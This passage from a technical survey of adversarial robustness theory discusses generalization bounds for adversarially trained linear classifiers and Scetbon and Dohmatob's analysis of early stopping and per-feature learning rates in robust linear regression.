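These bounds assume that the data do not concentrate too much in any direction. If instead all inputs, including misclassified ones, lie at least γ₀ from the best classifier's boundary, the bound improves to OPT/(γ₀ − δ) for perturbation budgets δ below γ₀.

The proof shows that the weights stay within a fixed distance of a good reference vector until training reaches the good classifier. This limits how far the attacked loss on new data can exceed the training loss. The theorem does not identify which step to stop at, although held-out data could be used to find it. It also does not prove that later steps are worse, so it supports early stopping but does not show that robust overfitting occurs.

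The bounds are also loose for overparameterized models. With OPT = 1%, the ℓ2 bound is about 10%, ignoring constants, but the ℓ∞ bound exceeds 100% when p = 10,000. The ℓ2 result also assumes that the inputs have length at most 1 and that their density in any two directions stays below a fixed constant. These assumptions conflict when p is large, because inputs that short must be tightly concentrated in some directions. For Gaussian inputs rescaled to a typical length of 1, the same argument gives a bound of about p^(1/4)√OPT, which is also uninformative at p = 10,000.

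Zou and colleagues obtained better bounds by replacing the logistic loss with a non-convex loss that levels off for badly misclassified points. If the attack budget and the error without an attack are small enough, the error is of order OPT under ℓ2 attacks and at most of order p^(1/4) OPT under ℓ∞ attacks.

### Early stopping with unlimited data

In regression, stopping early can help even when the model cannot overfit. Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, study ordinary gradient descent with infinitely many examples, which converges to the true weights β₀. The attacker can move the input in any direction while the target stays at x·β₀, so even the true weights are vulnerable.

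With isotropic Gaussian features, gradient descent from zero moves in a straight line towards β₀. Under ℓ2 attacks with budget δ, training to convergence is best if δ is at most √(2/π), about 0.80, and not training at all is best if δ is at least 1.25. Between these budgets, stopping partway is best. At δ = 1, for example, stopping halfway to β₀ gives an adversarial risk of 0.90‖β₀‖₂², the lowest of any linear model, compared with ‖β₀‖₂² at either end of the path.

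For Gaussian features with any covariance, gradient descent stopped at the best time has an ℓ2 adversarial risk within a factor of 1.6862 of the lowest a linear model can achieve. The proof matches gradient descent stopped at time t with ridge regression whose penalty is proportional to 1/t. An earlier result showed that the optimal model under ℓ2 attacks is a ridge solution.

Other attack norms can break this guarantee. Suppose there are two isotropic features, β₀ = (0.1, 1), and the attack norm is √(u₁²/100 + 100u₂²) with δ = 1, so the attacker can change the first feature by up to 10 but the second by only 0.1. Dropping the first feature gives an adversarial risk of about 0.04. Gradient descent learns both features at the same relative rate, so it never drops the first, and its best adversarial risk is 0.91. Scetbon and Dohmatob prove that the ratio between these two risks can grow without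 limit in examples of this kind, and that the same can happen under ℓ∞ attacks as p grows.

This failure is consistent with the benefit of early stopping in Donhauser and colleagues' ℓ∞ experiments, because they trained on attacked inputs. The attack pushes small weights towards zero during training, whereas ordinary gradient descent on isotropic features only scales all the weights by the same factor.

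Giving each feature its own learning rate can solve the problem. For uncorrelated features and any ℓq attack, suitable rates and a suitable stopping time bring the adversarial risk within a factor of 1.1124 of the optimum. The right rates depend on the attack and the data, so Scetbon and Dohmatob also propose a method that does not require choosing rates. It estimates β₀ and the covariance of the features, then uses those estimates to minimise the earlier upper bound (√R + δ‖β‖_*)². The resulting adversarial risk is within the same factor of the optimum, plus an estimation error. With more features than examples, that error can be large unless β₀ has some structure, such as only k nonzero weights. With that structure and a known covariance, the error shrinks roughly like k log(p/k)/n.
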